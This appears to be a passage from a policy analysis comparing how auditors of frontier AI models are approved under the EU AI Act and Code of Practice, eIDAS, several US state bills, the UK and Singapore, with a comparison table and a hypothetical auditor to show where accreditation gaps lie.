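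The commitment also has exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It can show that it looked by, for example, keeping a public call for applicants open for 20 working days. The second exception is understandable while so few organisations can do the work, but it lets developers go unaudited when auditors are scarce. A list of approved evaluators would make it harder for developers to claim that none were available.

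The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so when the information a developer has supplied is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has been able to use these powers in full since August 2026.

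This resembles an eIDAS supervisory body's power to order an extra audit of Farol at any time. But an accredited assessor already audits Farol regularly, whereas a frontier developer may never have had a regular audit. The Commission's experts also have no lasting status, so even if they do excellent work on one model, a hospital or an insurer cannot look them up and hire them based on it.

### The schemes side by side

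eIDAS appears twice in the table because it approves assessors and providers separately, and an AI auditor could be compared with either.

| Scheme | Who approves the auditor? | Criteria | Public list with status history? | Re-checks | Withdrawal | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS: assessors | National accreditation body | EN ISO/IEC 17065 and ETSI EN 319 403-1 | No signed list; the accreditor discloses past scope on request | Monitoring by the accreditor | By the accreditor | Yes, for providers that want qualified status |
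| eIDAS: providers | Supervisory body | eIDAS, NIS 2 and ETSI standards | Yes, signed and permanent | Yearly visit; full audit every 24 months | By the supervisory body, service by service | Yes, to gain and keep the status |
| White House Accord | Nobody | None reported | No | None | None | No, the pledge is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence and independence, as set out in the Act | No | None of the auditor | None; penalties fall on the developer | Yes, every year from 2028 |
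| California AB 1405 | A state agency registers it | Information and a fee | A register by 2029, with no duty to show history | Updates within 90 days of a change | By the agency, after notice | No, but only registered auditors may do covered audits |
| California SB 813 | The same agency | Due by 1 January 2028 | No duty to publish names | Yearly report from the auditor | Procedures due by 1 January 2028 | No |
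| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Under study | No | None | None | No |
| United Kingdom: ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | UKAS | Standards for certifiers of management systems | A directory of current accreditations | Monitoring by UKAS | By UKAS | No |
| Singapore | AI Verify Foundation | Testing guidelines, plus checks on the firm | Names announced; no history yet | New application every 12 months | Lapses unless renewed | No |
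| EU: notified bodies | National notifying authority | The AI Act; accreditation is the usual evidence | Yes, including withdrawn notifications | Monitoring by the authority | By the authority | Only for some high-risk systems |
| EU: evaluators under the Code | Nobody; the developer chooses | Expertise, experience and security | No | None | None | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| EU: experts for the Commission | European Commission | Expertise and independence | No, it appoints them case by case | None between cases | The role ends with the case | When the Commission orders an evaluation |

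No scheme in the table both requires a regular audit of frontier developers and has an authority approve the auditor first. Illinois requires the audit, and California's SB 813 may eventually supply approved auditors. Together they could come close to an eIDAS-style system, because a developer in Illinois could hire an organisation designated by California and cite the designation as evidence of the auditor's competence.

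This will be impossible at first, because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria for designation. An auditor would then still have to apply, and the agency would have to examine it. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably go to firms that no American state has examined. Developers could use the audits they promised in the White House Accord as practice, and Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before the law requires one. The firms that carried out those early audits would then have a year's head start on other auditors, and any weak habits they picked up under the accord could become the "best practices" that auditors must follow under the Illinois Act.

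An auditor could also hold several statuses that mean different things. By 2029 Marlpit might be on California's register, have a one-year accreditation in Singapore for testing chatbots, and have carried out an Illinois audit. Its website could truthfully describe it as registered, accredited and experienced in statutory audits of frontier AI. None of this would show that an authority had tested whether Marlpit can judge the safety of a frontier model.

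The lack of a dated history matters more as these statuses multiply. To check an old Marlpit report, a hospital would need to know which statuses Marlpit held on the date of the report, and for what kind of work. It would have to ask a California agency, which need not keep past registrations on its website, and a Singapore foundation, whose accreditations lapse every year. For Illinois, it could read the published copy of the audit report, which describes the auditor's methods and names the people who took part, but no official would have confirmed that those people were qualified.
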